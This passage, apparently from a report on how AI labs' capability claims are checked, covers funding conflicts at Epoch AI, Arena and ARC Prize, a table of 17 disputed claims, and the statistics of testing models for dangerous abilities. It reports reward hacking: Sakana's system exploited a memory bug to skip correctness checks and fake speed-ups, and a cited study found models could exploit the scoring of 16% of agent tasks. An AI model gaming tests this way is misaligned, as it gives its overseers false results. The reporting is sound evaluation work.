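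The prompts given to an AI reveal whether a person supplied the key idea. Complete, dated logs can also show who proposed each step and how many attempts failed before it. In its report on Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic published dated passages of Claude's reasoning and linked them to individual theorems. This is more than most companies provide, but Anthropic chose the passages and shortened some, so they can't show how often people intervened.

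Repeat runs would be even more informative. Suppose ten fresh copies of the model received only Alpöge's opening instructions, and another ten also received his later suggestions. If eight copies in each group found a proof, his later suggestions mattered little. If eight in the second group found one but none in the first did, the model needed those suggestions.

Such runs would be expensive for a proof of this size, and they would have to use the November model without internet access. A later model may have trained on the published proof and could reproduce the argument without inventing anything. The version of Claude that Alpöge used is unreleased, so only Anthropic can run the experiment or let someone else do it.

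## Who pays the checkers and what they stand to gain

Developers control much of what a checker needs, including early access to models and free computing, and they often provide money. A checker that depends on them has a *conflict of interest*, meaning it would gain more from one verdict than from another. Evidence that the checker reached the wrong verdict has to be more specific than a conflict, such as a favourable score that nobody else can reproduce, a rule that the checker waived only for a sponsor, or a message asking for a change.

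| Checker | Gains from the verdict | Gains from attention | Gains from good terms with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Credit for a solution or a refutation | Reputation and co-authors | Unreleased models, sometimes a job |
| Leaderboard companies | Little directly | More voters, whose data they can sell | Paying customers |
| Prize foundations | A test that stays hard stays useful | Donations and influence | Donations, free credits, early tests |
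| Non-profit testers | Little directly | Donations and commissions | Commissions and early access |

The Clay Mathematics Institute, by contrast, has a financial incentive to reject proofs, since it pays $1 million if it accepts one and nothing if it refuses. However, it created the prizes in order to award them.

### Unpaid work on the Erdős problems

Most volunteers on Thomas Bloom's site work for interest and credit. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support, told Quanta Magazine that the site had "honestly changed my life". In November 2025 he posted an argument there, which Terence Tao challenged and then accepted. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who left college without finishing, have since written a paper on Problem 1196 with Tao and other established mathematicians.

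Erdős offered prizes, from $10 to thousands of dollars, for solving many of his problems, and a foundation in Iowa has promised to honour them. But nobody pays the person who finds the mistake in a wrong solution.

AI has made that second job much bigger. Bloom described people with little mathematical training who get a model to write a proof, check it and turn it into a paper of 100 to 200 pages. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. An author may produce a 150-page paper this way in an evening, but a careful reader who needs half an hour per page would take 75 hours, or about two working weeks, to read it.

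Tao has stepped away from the site's community to get his own work done. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. If more people leave, claims will probably go unresolved rather than be judged wrongly. Volunteers could reasonably refuse to read a long AI-written proof until its author has had it checked in Lean, which would shift most of the work back to the author.

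Unpaid checkers can still have rivalries. Barreto's claim about Problem 333 involved an OpenAI model, and KoishiChan, who refuted it, was replying for a team led by Google DeepMind. The refutation held up because anyone could read the 1977 paper. Public sceptics and enthusiasts have a milder conflict of interest, since each side gets attention when a dispute goes its way.

Checkers can also have job prospects at the companies whose claims they assess. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto was one of the nine mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's unit distance proof in May 2026, and called it "a really impressive piece of work". In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving to work at OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected his opinion. Tim Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading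 journal without hesitation, and other mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath when Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use shared online editors, so many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

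The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth appeared on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%, and it thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark". It didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers. Both facts came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments.

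Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see every problem, and every solution except those to a *holdout set* of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written consent to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

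Epoch gave two slightly different reasons for its silence. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented it from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later clarified that it needed permission to name OpenAI but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why the mathematicians didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them heard nothing about a sponsor. Epoch accepted the blame for that omission.

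Besiroglu wrote as if the holdout set already existed, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's shortform* that Epoch was still building it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, confirmed this. He thought OpenAI's 25% score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

OpenAI had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Readers on LessWrong urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, and one offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it.

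A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose it tries ten training methods, runs the ten resulting models on FrontierMath and develops the best one further. It has then chosen that model partly for its FrontierMath score. OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed any score Epoch published. The best evidence that it didn't is the 10% Epoch gave the released o3, which embarrassed OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Epoch's later checks for leaks also found no significant advantage for OpenAI. But the secrecy did harm regardless of the scores, because some of the mathematicians might have refused the work if they had known who would own it.

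### Epoch AI's income since then

Epoch AI now publishes its donors and larger clients. *Our funding* lists donations from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, adding up to about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total is about 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount, so Epoch depends far more on this one donor than on AI developers.

Epoch still works for developers, though. Its listed work for 2025 and 2026 includes model evaluations for xAI and Google DeepMind, and an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. The audit was presumably connected with Epoch's June 2026 correction of the benchmark, which raised other companies' scores as well as OpenAI's.

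The Google DeepMind entry for 2026 is an evaluation of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. The system ran without the computing limits that applied to other models, which looks more like special treatment for a client. But the difference in conditions is public, so readers can discount the score. Epoch was not lenient with xAI, since it generally counted Grok 4's connection failures as wrong answers.

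Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it earns a little when AI companies do well. It argues that any gains would come when its work matters most. A single benchmark score is unlikely to affect the value of a diversified portfolio, and nobody has linked these investments to any of its verdicts.

Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has better terms. It consists of unsolved problems, each with a *verifier*, a program that checks a proposed answer. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells verifier access to anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. People without access can email a solution, and Epoch will try to run the verifier for them. Bloom, who has publicly criticised OpenAI, sits on the editorial board that selects the problems.

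### Arena's customers and investors

LMSYS (2024) described Chatbot Arena as an open-source project by LMSYS members and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. By April 2025, its founders had formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., according to Contrary Research. The company raised $100 million that May, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, then $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October.

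The university now has a financial interest in the project that began in its laboratory. LMArena (2026) names the university's investment arm as one of the two leaders of the January round. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the leaders of the October round. Both firms have also invested in companies that Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

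Arena's leaderboard is free, and the company earns its money from a service it launched in September 2025. The service, described in LMArena's *New Product*, offers detailed evaluations, samples of voters' feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Annualised revenue (a year's income at the current rate) was $30 million when Arena announced its January funding round and had passed $100 million by June.

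According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and doesn't recur automatically. A dissatisfied laboratory could therefore cut its spending quickly. In October, investors valued Arena at about 30 times its annualised revenue, a price that makes sense only if they expect its sales to grow substantially.

Arena sells laboratories information that can help them climb its own ranking. It said in its launch announcement that the service should help customers improve their models, and a model that voters like better will usually rank higher. This isn't dishonest if the model has improved, but a developer that can't afford the service learns less about what Arena's voters want. Larger companies may also have an advantage from private testing.

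Other ranking companies have similar conflicts. Sacra estimates in *Design Arena* that the voting site of that name reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mainly from a few leading laboratories that pay for private evaluations, data on people's preferences and launch-day benchmarking. Artificial Analysis's rankings also cover firms that could become its customers.

Arena promised to judge all publicly released models by the same method, regardless of any commercial interest. Nobody has shown that a payment raised a model's score. But Arena's two best-known disputes, over Meta's Maverick model and *The Leaderboard Illusion*, came before the paid service, so neither shows how Arena treats a paying customer. A better test would compare customers' ranks on Arena with their ranks elsewhere, before and after they began to pay, but outsiders would need to know when each customer's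 payments began.

Arena's critics had an interest too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* began after the researchers submitted one of Cohere's models to Arena and it seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones, they explain in a passage that Willison quotes. A competitor's complaint can still be right, and Arena conceded part of this one.

### Laboratories' donations to ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation started with its founders' support and then attracted individual donors. Five companies were the first AI laboratories to donate, and ARC Prize said it would spend their money on more and better games for ARC-AGI-3, the software to run them, and help for researchers. The companies were therefore helping to fund a benchmark that might be used to test their own models.

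Donors want high scores, but the foundation also has a reason to prefer low ones. Once every new model can complete a test, the test is no longer very informative and the foundation has to build another. These opposing interests may not cancel out.

ARC Prize says sponsors can't see hidden questions, influence the methods or delay a result. It accepts free API credits on the same terms. Nobody has shown that a donation changed a score. The foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a second score and spent large sums testing it, but there is some evidence that these weren't favours to OpenAI. It had started to fix the memory problem before OpenAI complained, and it had also exceeded its spending limit for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

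### Bets on the leaderboard

Some people with no connection to a developer bet on rankings. Prediction markets such as Polymarket let them bet on which company's model will lead Arena on a given date. The payout depends only on which company is first, so a one-point lead pays as much as a fifty-point lead, even if the gap is smaller than the margin of error.

Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a company ranks first (these prices are invented). A bettor who spends $10,000 will make a profit of $15,000 if the company does. Suppose also that the company's model is 2 points behind the leader, and that each of the two has 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. By Arena's formula, about 60 extra votes for the company's model or against the leader would close the gap. If each model appears in 1% of comparisons, the bettor would see one of them about once in 50 comparisons and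 would need roughly 3,000 comparisons to cast those votes, which works out to a profit of about $5 per comparison.

The bettor would also have to recognise the anonymous models and get past Arena's filters. The vote-rigging experiments by Min and colleagues used a copy of old votes, so they show that manipulation is possible but not that a bettor has tried it.

Trading on private information would be easier. Arena gives developers the results of tests on unreleased models, so a developer's employees may know before the public does that a new model will take the lead. An employee who bet on that knowledge would be cheating other bettors, but the ranking would still be correct.

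People also bet on verdicts about single claims. During the FrontierMath dispute, a LessWrong reader suggested a Manifold market on whether o3's performance would hold up. Manifold is known for play-money betting, so there was little reason to cheat.

### Whether developers have to pay

Epoch defended its FrontierMath contract by saying that good tests are expensive. It said it had approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided the money and technical expertise. A LessWrong reader estimated the cost at $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI had commissioned, so the real cost may have been lower.

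Philanthropic donors can afford sums like these. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $4.1 million in April 2024, although that grant presumably also covered salaries and other research. Schmidt Sciences later paid for the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. OpenAI may have been the only willing funder in 2024, but a tester with Epoch's reputation would now find it harder to argue that it has no other choice.

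Computing is a larger problem because the expense recurs with every new model. The foundation's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $358,500 at retail prices. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, which would cover all twelve runs but not the same tests on several more models. A tester without free credits would have to test fewer settings or use smaller samples.

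The defence is strongest for access. Only a developer can let a checker test a model before its release, or promise not to keep the hidden questions the checker sends to its servers. Neither requires the checker to accept a donation. A checker can instead wait for the release and pay like any other customer, but news coverage will then carry only the developer's figure for days or weeks.

### What each safeguard covers

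Disclosing financial interests lets readers discount a verdict, but it has to happen early enough to matter. FrontierMath's contributors learned who owned their problems only after handing them over, and Matt Shumer's investment in his data supplier came out only after he had launched Reflection 70B. Epoch now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. It lists its clients by name and year but not how much they paid, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from OpenAI.

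ARC Prize's recusal rule requires board members and staff to disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any laboratory whose models the foundation tests, and to stay out of decisions about that laboratory. The foundation can't recuse itself as a whole, and if it refused to test its donors' models, it might have few leading models left to rank. The rule may also not cover an interest in a competitor of the tested laboratory. The foundation's founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, started an AI research company called Ndea in 2025, which could benefit if other companies' methods looked weak. Nobody has shown that this interest affected a score.

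Fixed publication dates stop a sponsor from hiding a bad result. ARC Prize's 30-day deadline does this well for publicly released models, but a deadline can't prevent a checker from choosing favourable settings or deciding not to test a model.

Holdout questions reduce the advantage of a company that owns most of a test, but they don't address the company's funding. FrontierMath's holdout set is also only a partial safeguard, because OpenAI receives the 50 problems without the solutions, and a company with many mathematicians could work out some of the answers itself.

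Outside panels can object to an unfair method, but they need enough time and authority to look at results. ARC Prize announced four academics who would "audit" its testing and said it expected to add more. The current policy lists three, whose role is only to provide a high-level review. A panel like that could have questioned the $10,000 limit but would probably not notice if someone had run one model with unusual settings.

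The best protection against one checker's conflict of interest is to use several checkers that don't all depend on the same company. OpenAI pays Arena for evaluations, has commissioned work from Epoch and gives METR early access under a confidentiality agreement. If all three praised an OpenAI model, their agreement would still be good evidence, because they use different methods and a false result would have to get past each of them. But a tester that used a donor's money to buy access to the released model at the ordinary price would add more than another checker with OpenAI as a client.

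## How often claims and verdicts have been reversed

Of the 17 disputes listed below, four ended with the claim upheld, six with it narrowed and six with it overturned. One remains unsettled after more than five years. Most of these cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often AI developers are wrong in general.

### The disputes

A case qualifies if someone made a specific public claim about what an AI system had done, and somebody publicly objected to it or published an independent check between 2023 and 2026. This rule leaves out OpenAI's unit distance proof, because the first reviewers were people the company had invited. The last four rows cover findings by adjudicators and test makers, including some they corrected themselves.

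Each duration runs from when the claim appears until the claimant concedes or a checker publishes a finding that later evidence hasn't overturned. Figures marked "about" or "up to" are estimates based on approximate dates.

| Claim | Who contested or checked it | Days to first challenge | Days to settlement | Verdict | What was corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI lays out chips better than people (June 2021) | Researchers inside and outside Google | Up to 580 | Not settled | Unresolved | *Nature* added an addendum |
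| GPT-4 gets a perfect score on MIT coursework (June 2023) | Three MIT students | 2 | 9 | Overturned | The paper was withdrawn |
| Reflection 70B is the top open model (September 2024) | Artificial Analysis, users | 2 | About 27 | Overturned | Scores and download page |
| o3 scores 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | LessWrong readers, then Epoch AI | 12–42 | 119 | Narrowed | Epoch published its own 10% |
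| Sakana AI's system makes code 10 to 100 times faster (February 2025) | Users on X | About 1 | About 1 | Overturned | Testing software and results |
| Meta's Maverick ranks second on Arena (April 2025) | Users, Arena | A few | About 7 | Narrowed | Arena ranked the released model |
| Sapient's small model scores 41% on ARC-AGI-1 (June 2025) | ARC Prize | About 60 | About 60 | Upheld | The explanation, not the score |
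| GPT-5 solves ten "unsolved" Erdős problems (October 2025) | Thomas Bloom | Up to 3 | Up to 3 | Narrowed | OpenAI's Kevin Weil deleted his post |
| GPT-5.2 is first to solve an open Erdős problem alone, no. 333 (December 2025) | KoishiChan | 0 | 0 | Overturned | Kevin Barreto admitted the error |
| GPT-5.2 solves Erdős Problem 728 (January 2026) | Forum participants | Up to 2 | About 2 | Upheld | The model extended its proof |
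| Cursor's agents build a web browser from scratch (January 2026) | Programmers | 2 | 5 | Narrowed | The code, so that it would run |
| Claude finds the origin of the NSA's seeds (October 2026) | Filippo Valsorda | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | Upheld | Nothing |
| Claude and Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Andrew Sutherland, volunteers | 0 | 1 | Upheld | Nothing |
| SWE-bench Verified's tasks are fair (OpenAI, 2024) | OpenAI | Over a year | Over a year | Narrowed | OpenAI advised against using it |
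| About 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems is faulty (Epoch AI, November 2024) | Epoch AI | About 540 | About 570 | Overturned | Epoch released a new version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, July 2026) | OpenAI | Up to 28 | About 60 | Narrowed | Later models get two scores |
| Lean's kernel accepts a disproof of the Collatz conjecture (July 2026) | Kiran Gopinathan | 3 | 3 | Overturned | The kernel |

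Some of these verdicts are judgement calls. The Reflection 70B claim counts as overturned because the model missed its announced scores, although its corrected scores were respectable. The Problem 728 claim counts as upheld because the model completed its proof within two days, but a stricter judge might say the original claim was narrowed.

### An exam, some fast code and a browser

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) reported "a perfect solve rate" for GPT-4 on questions from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses, excluding questions with images. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the paper the next morning and suspected the dataset within two hours. Analytics India Magazine reported that some of the questions were incomplete, so a perfect score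 was suspicious. iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* explains that the study used few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in front of a question. For a significant part of the test, the students compared the result to giving someone the answers just before an exam.

The students then put the questions to GPT-4 without examples. Of the first 96 answers they graded, about 58% were correct and 32% wrong. These figures are not a corrected score for the paper, because the grading was unfinished and the paper also used more elaborate prompts. The incomplete questions and leaked answers are stronger evidence, since no legitimate prompt can supply information missing from a question. On 24 June, three of the professors who co-wrote the paper issued a public statement, and another co-author, Iddo Drori, withdrew the paper.

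Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced in February 2025 that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make common AI operations run 10 to 100 times faster. The system wrote *CUDA kernels*, small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips, unrelated to Lean's kernel. Users on X tried the code, and one found it ran three times slower than the standard version, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, found a bug, and Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid some correctness checks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one such trick, in which a program does no work and the test reads a result from memory that the program has reused.

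Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana had already thrown out some early results in which the system cheated by reusing earlier output, so the company had some warning. Its chief executive later put the real gain nearer 10% to 100%, or at most twice as fast. In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published Sakana's own study of the problem, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their newer system made code 3.13 times faster on average, but only 1.49 times faster once they excluded tasks with exploitable faults. Some programs that passed the original checks had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana's median speed-up at launch was 1.52 times for the tasks it had improved, so a more cautious headline claim might have held up.

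Cursor, a coding tool company, wrote on 14 January 2026 that its AI agents had run for nearly a week and produced over a million lines of code while "building a web browser from scratch". Two days later embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the code wouldn't compile and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Another critic, nindalf, noted that the project used existing libraries to read web pages and run JavaScript. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, replied in a forum as wilsonzlin that he had uploaded a repaired version. He agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts, but said they had built much of the rest, including most of the page layout. On 19 January Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed the new instructions and got the browser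 working. It displayed pages legibly, with some obvious glitches.

The critics were right that the announcement had no working instructions and that "from scratch" was an exaggeration. But embedding-shapes went too far in saying that the browser had apparently never compiled. In an interview, Lin said the agents saved thousands of versions per hour at their peak, and that he let them introduce small errors and fix them a few versions later (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). At that rate, 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 versions cover six minutes at most. The interview also revealed that JavaScript was switched off because the agents' own engine for it didn't work yet. Embedding-shapes later built a much smaller browser in three days with a single agent and no borrowed Rust libraries (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*).

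### Five years of argument about chip layouts

Chip designers place a chip's large components, called *macros*, so that the wires between them stay short and signals arrive on time. In June 2021 researchers at Google, led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, reported in *Nature* that an AI system trained by trial and error did this better than human experts. They also compared it with RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego, and with *simulated annealing*, an older method that makes many small changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a dead end. They tested their system, now called AlphaChip, on five blocks of Google's chips, whose designs are secret.

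Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), also at San Diego, reconstructed missing parts of the code and tested it on public designs. Igor Markov reports in his critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), that simulated annealing and commercial software both did better. He also cites a second group, partly inside Google, which found that Google's method needed wires 60% longer than RePlAce's on one public IBM design.

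Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego researchers hadn't run the published method. The method calls for pre-training AlphaChip on other chips, which the San Diego team skipped. The team also used 26 processes to collect experience for the system, where Google had used 512, and stopped some training runs early. The objection about pre-training is strong because, in Google's own test, a system without it took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Goldie and colleagues add that even the San Diego team's weakened version beat RePlAce.

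However, outsiders can't repeat the experiment with practice included, because Google hasn't released the 20 blocks it trained AlphaChip on. Google later published a trained model, but Markov objects that it didn't say which designs the model was trained on, so any public design used to test the model might have been in its training data. A fair rerun would need practice and test designs that both sides accept.

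The journal didn't resolve the dispute either. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the performance claims were in question, and Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that an accompanying commentary had been withdrawn. A year later *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum. Goldie and colleagues quote the editors as saying there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum added results for only one more secret block and answered none of the main concerns. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the addendum also disclosed that the study had used component positions from commercial design software. Goldie and colleagues tested one block without that information and found that wire length changed by less than 1%.

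Neither side is neutral. Goldie and her co-authors are defending their own paper. They say that Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, that he had co-written one of the two evaluations he reviewed, and that he disclosed neither fact.

Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. This is good evidence that its engineers found the method useful, since a bad layout would be expensive, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative on the same design. Patrick Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that Google could end the argument by running the public benchmarks itself. The title of a recent paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), suggests that the wider question about reinforcement learning is still open too.

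### How long disputes take

In 11 of the 17 disputes, anyone with the right skills could check the evidence, such as downloadable weights, published code, a proof or an old paper. Ten of those 11 ended within four weeks, and eight within nine days. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were public all along, but more than a year passed before OpenAI published its audit.

The other six depended on hidden questions, secret designs or a version of a model that outsiders couldn't obtain. Only the Maverick dispute ended within a month, because Arena already had the votes for the experimental model and could quickly add the released one. The disputes over Sapient's model and GPT-5.6 Sol took about two months each, the one over o3 took four, and the one over FrontierMath took about 19.

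Much of the delay in these cases came before anyone started checking. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath only a month after announcing the problem, but by then people had been relying on the test for a year and a half. ARC Prize's test of Sapient's model was the first challenge to the claim and also settled it. Epoch had to wait for OpenAI to release o3 before it could test the model. The chip dispute is the only one that has been slow because the two sides kept disagreeing about what a fair test would be.

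The comparison has a weakness, because claims that anyone can check also tend to be simpler. It is easier to decide whether a 1977 paper answers Problem 333 than whether one way of laying out chips is better than another. The Kepler conjecture is an exception, since its proof was very complicated but a computer could check it.

Checkers narrowed claims as often as they overturned them. The narrowed claims were usually partly true. Maverick's experimental version came second, GPT-5 found ten solutions, and Cursor's agents wrote most of a browser. But readers were misled about which model had come second, who had solved the problems first, or how much code the agents had borrowed. A rerun alone would not have revealed these faults.

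Adjudicators and test makers also had to change their own findings or tools (see the table's last four rows). ARC Prize's change was the mildest, because it left the 7.8% figure unchanged. An adjudicator's mistake can do more damage than a developer's, because it affects every model tested.

### Where corrections appear

Twelve of the 17 entries needed correcting, but only three corrections clearly appeared in the same place as the original claim. Barreto admitted his mistake on the page for Problem 333, Epoch put a warning on its benchmark page, and Reflection 70B's download page no longer has its chart or its boast. In two other cases, the original changed without an explanation there of what was wrong. Weil deleted his post. The MIT paper was withdrawn, but the only reason given on its page is that the team "did not receive permission to release the data". The abstract still claims a perfect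 solve rate, and someone who finds the page today would not learn that this main result was unreliable.

Most of the other seven corrections came out elsewhere, for instance in a checker's own results or a forum reply, so people who saw the claim may never have seen the correction. Cursor's announcement is the clearest example. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a post by Cursor's chief executive about the browser had over six million views. The article came out a week after embedding-shapes' criticism and described the browser as buggy and incomplete, but it didn't mention the failed builds or the borrowed libraries.

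Coverage of Sakana's claim was better. Halfacree put the company's apology at the top of his original article, so anyone who follows an old link sees the correction first. Four days after the announcement, the newsletter Import AI (2025) described both the claim and the cheating. Specialists also remembered the problem. In March 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 programs. For each task, it used the fastest Sakana program that did not game the test.

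These examples show that a correction can reach later readers and specialists, but not how many of the original readers saw it. Measuring that would require following the same people over time, or at least comparing view counts for a claim and its correction. View counts alone would overstate the overlap, because many people who read a correction may never have believed the claim.

### Why the table doesn't give an error rate

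People tend to check claims that are famous, surprising or suspicious. The three MIT students investigated the GPT-4 paper because it had gone viral. Drori (2023) had already said in slides from February that his team's approaches solved "the entire curriculum". The first challenge came about 125 days after the slides and two days after the paper.

Suppose developers make 1,000 claims and 50 of them are false. If 40% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones are publicly disputed, there will be 20 disputes over false claims and 19 over true ones. About half of the disputed claims will be false, compared with 5% of all claims. The other 30 false claims will never be disputed, so they won't appear in any table of disputes.

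The table's totals are just as sensitive to which cases it includes. Checkers narrowed or overturned 12 of the 17 entries (71%). The table leaves out Epoch AI's eight successful reruns on GPQA Diamond because they were routine checks, not disputes about particular claims. Adding them would lower the share to 12 of 25 (48%), though developers would be no more honest or careful. Claims also far outnumber disputes. Only five of the claims in the table date from 2025, but Baack and colleagues found announcements for 139 models that year.

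The cases are also not independent of one another. Three concern Erdős problems, and the same small community of volunteers handled all three. Four involve FrontierMath or the ARC-AGI puzzles. A different selection could easily have contained more claims about robots, medicine or writing, which are often harder to check quickly.

Measuring the error rate would require rerunning a random sample of announced results, including unremarkable ones. Epoch's eight reruns are closer to this than the table is, but they cover one test and only each developer's best model. Even if 31% of all such scores were wrong, a random sample of eight would contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time.

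The closest large recent study, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), counted faulty tasks rather than false claims. It audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models, given only the task description, could exploit the scoring of 323 of them (16%). A model that can cheat on a task doesn't always do so, and a developer may remove such results before publishing. The 16% therefore measures the opportunity for false scores on those five benchmarks, and it is unknown how many published scores are inflated.

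## Relying on these checks for safety decisions

An inflated score on a coding test may cost a customer some money, but the harm could be enormous if testers wrongly conclude that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon and the developer releases it on that basis. Leaderboards, prize bodies and volunteers developed their methods for claims about scores and proofs, and those methods work less well for claims that a model is safe.

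### How claims about danger differ

In most disputes over scores, the developer gains by making its model look capable. But a developer that has promised extra safeguards for models above some level of ability benefits from a low score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for abilities that could cause severe harm, and a model that stays below them needs fewer precautions. A developer can get a low score without lying, because if it is happy with the score, it has no reason to look for settings that would raise it. Better settings can make a large difference. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by looking for them.

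The two possible mistakes also do very different amounts of harm. If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a safe one, release makes sense only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 1%. Being 90% sure of a verdict is good enough for a leaderboard but not for this decision.

Testers can't publish questions about making a weapon because the questions, and especially the answer key, could help a reader make one. Keeping this material secret also excludes outsiders who might notice mistakes. Auditors found faults in a large share of the tasks in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, even though experts had already reviewed both tests. A secret test of dangerous knowledge could have just as many faults.

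Finally, a check has to produce its answer before the model is released. Epoch AI waited four months to test OpenAI's o3 because the model wasn't available sooner, and most of the disputes over evidence that outsiders couldn't see took two months or longer. An answer that comes after release is too late for a model with published weights, because the developer can't take back downloaded copies.

### What fifty failures prove

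Suppose a tester gives a model a dangerous task 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/50, or 6%. The tester therefore can't rule out that the model succeeds about once in 17 tries. At a 6% success rate, someone who used the model 20 times would have a 71% chance of at least one success.

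Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 consecutive failures. At $300 per attempt, testing one task would cost $900,000.

Even then, the bound would apply only to the elicitation method used. At low effort, for example, OpenAI's memory features raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 17.5% to 98.0%. A tester with only the standard harness would have badly underestimated the model, and thousands more runs would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

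Several testers can do better than one if they work separately. As an invented example, suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that one team's test would miss it 30% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still 7%. If three independent teams find nothing, it falls to 0.7%. But if all three copy the same setup from the developer, the chance could stay close to 7%.

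If an outsider gets a model to do something its developer said it couldn't, and others can repeat the result, the developer's claim is false. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, so outsiders are better at disproving a claim of safety than at confirming one.

### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

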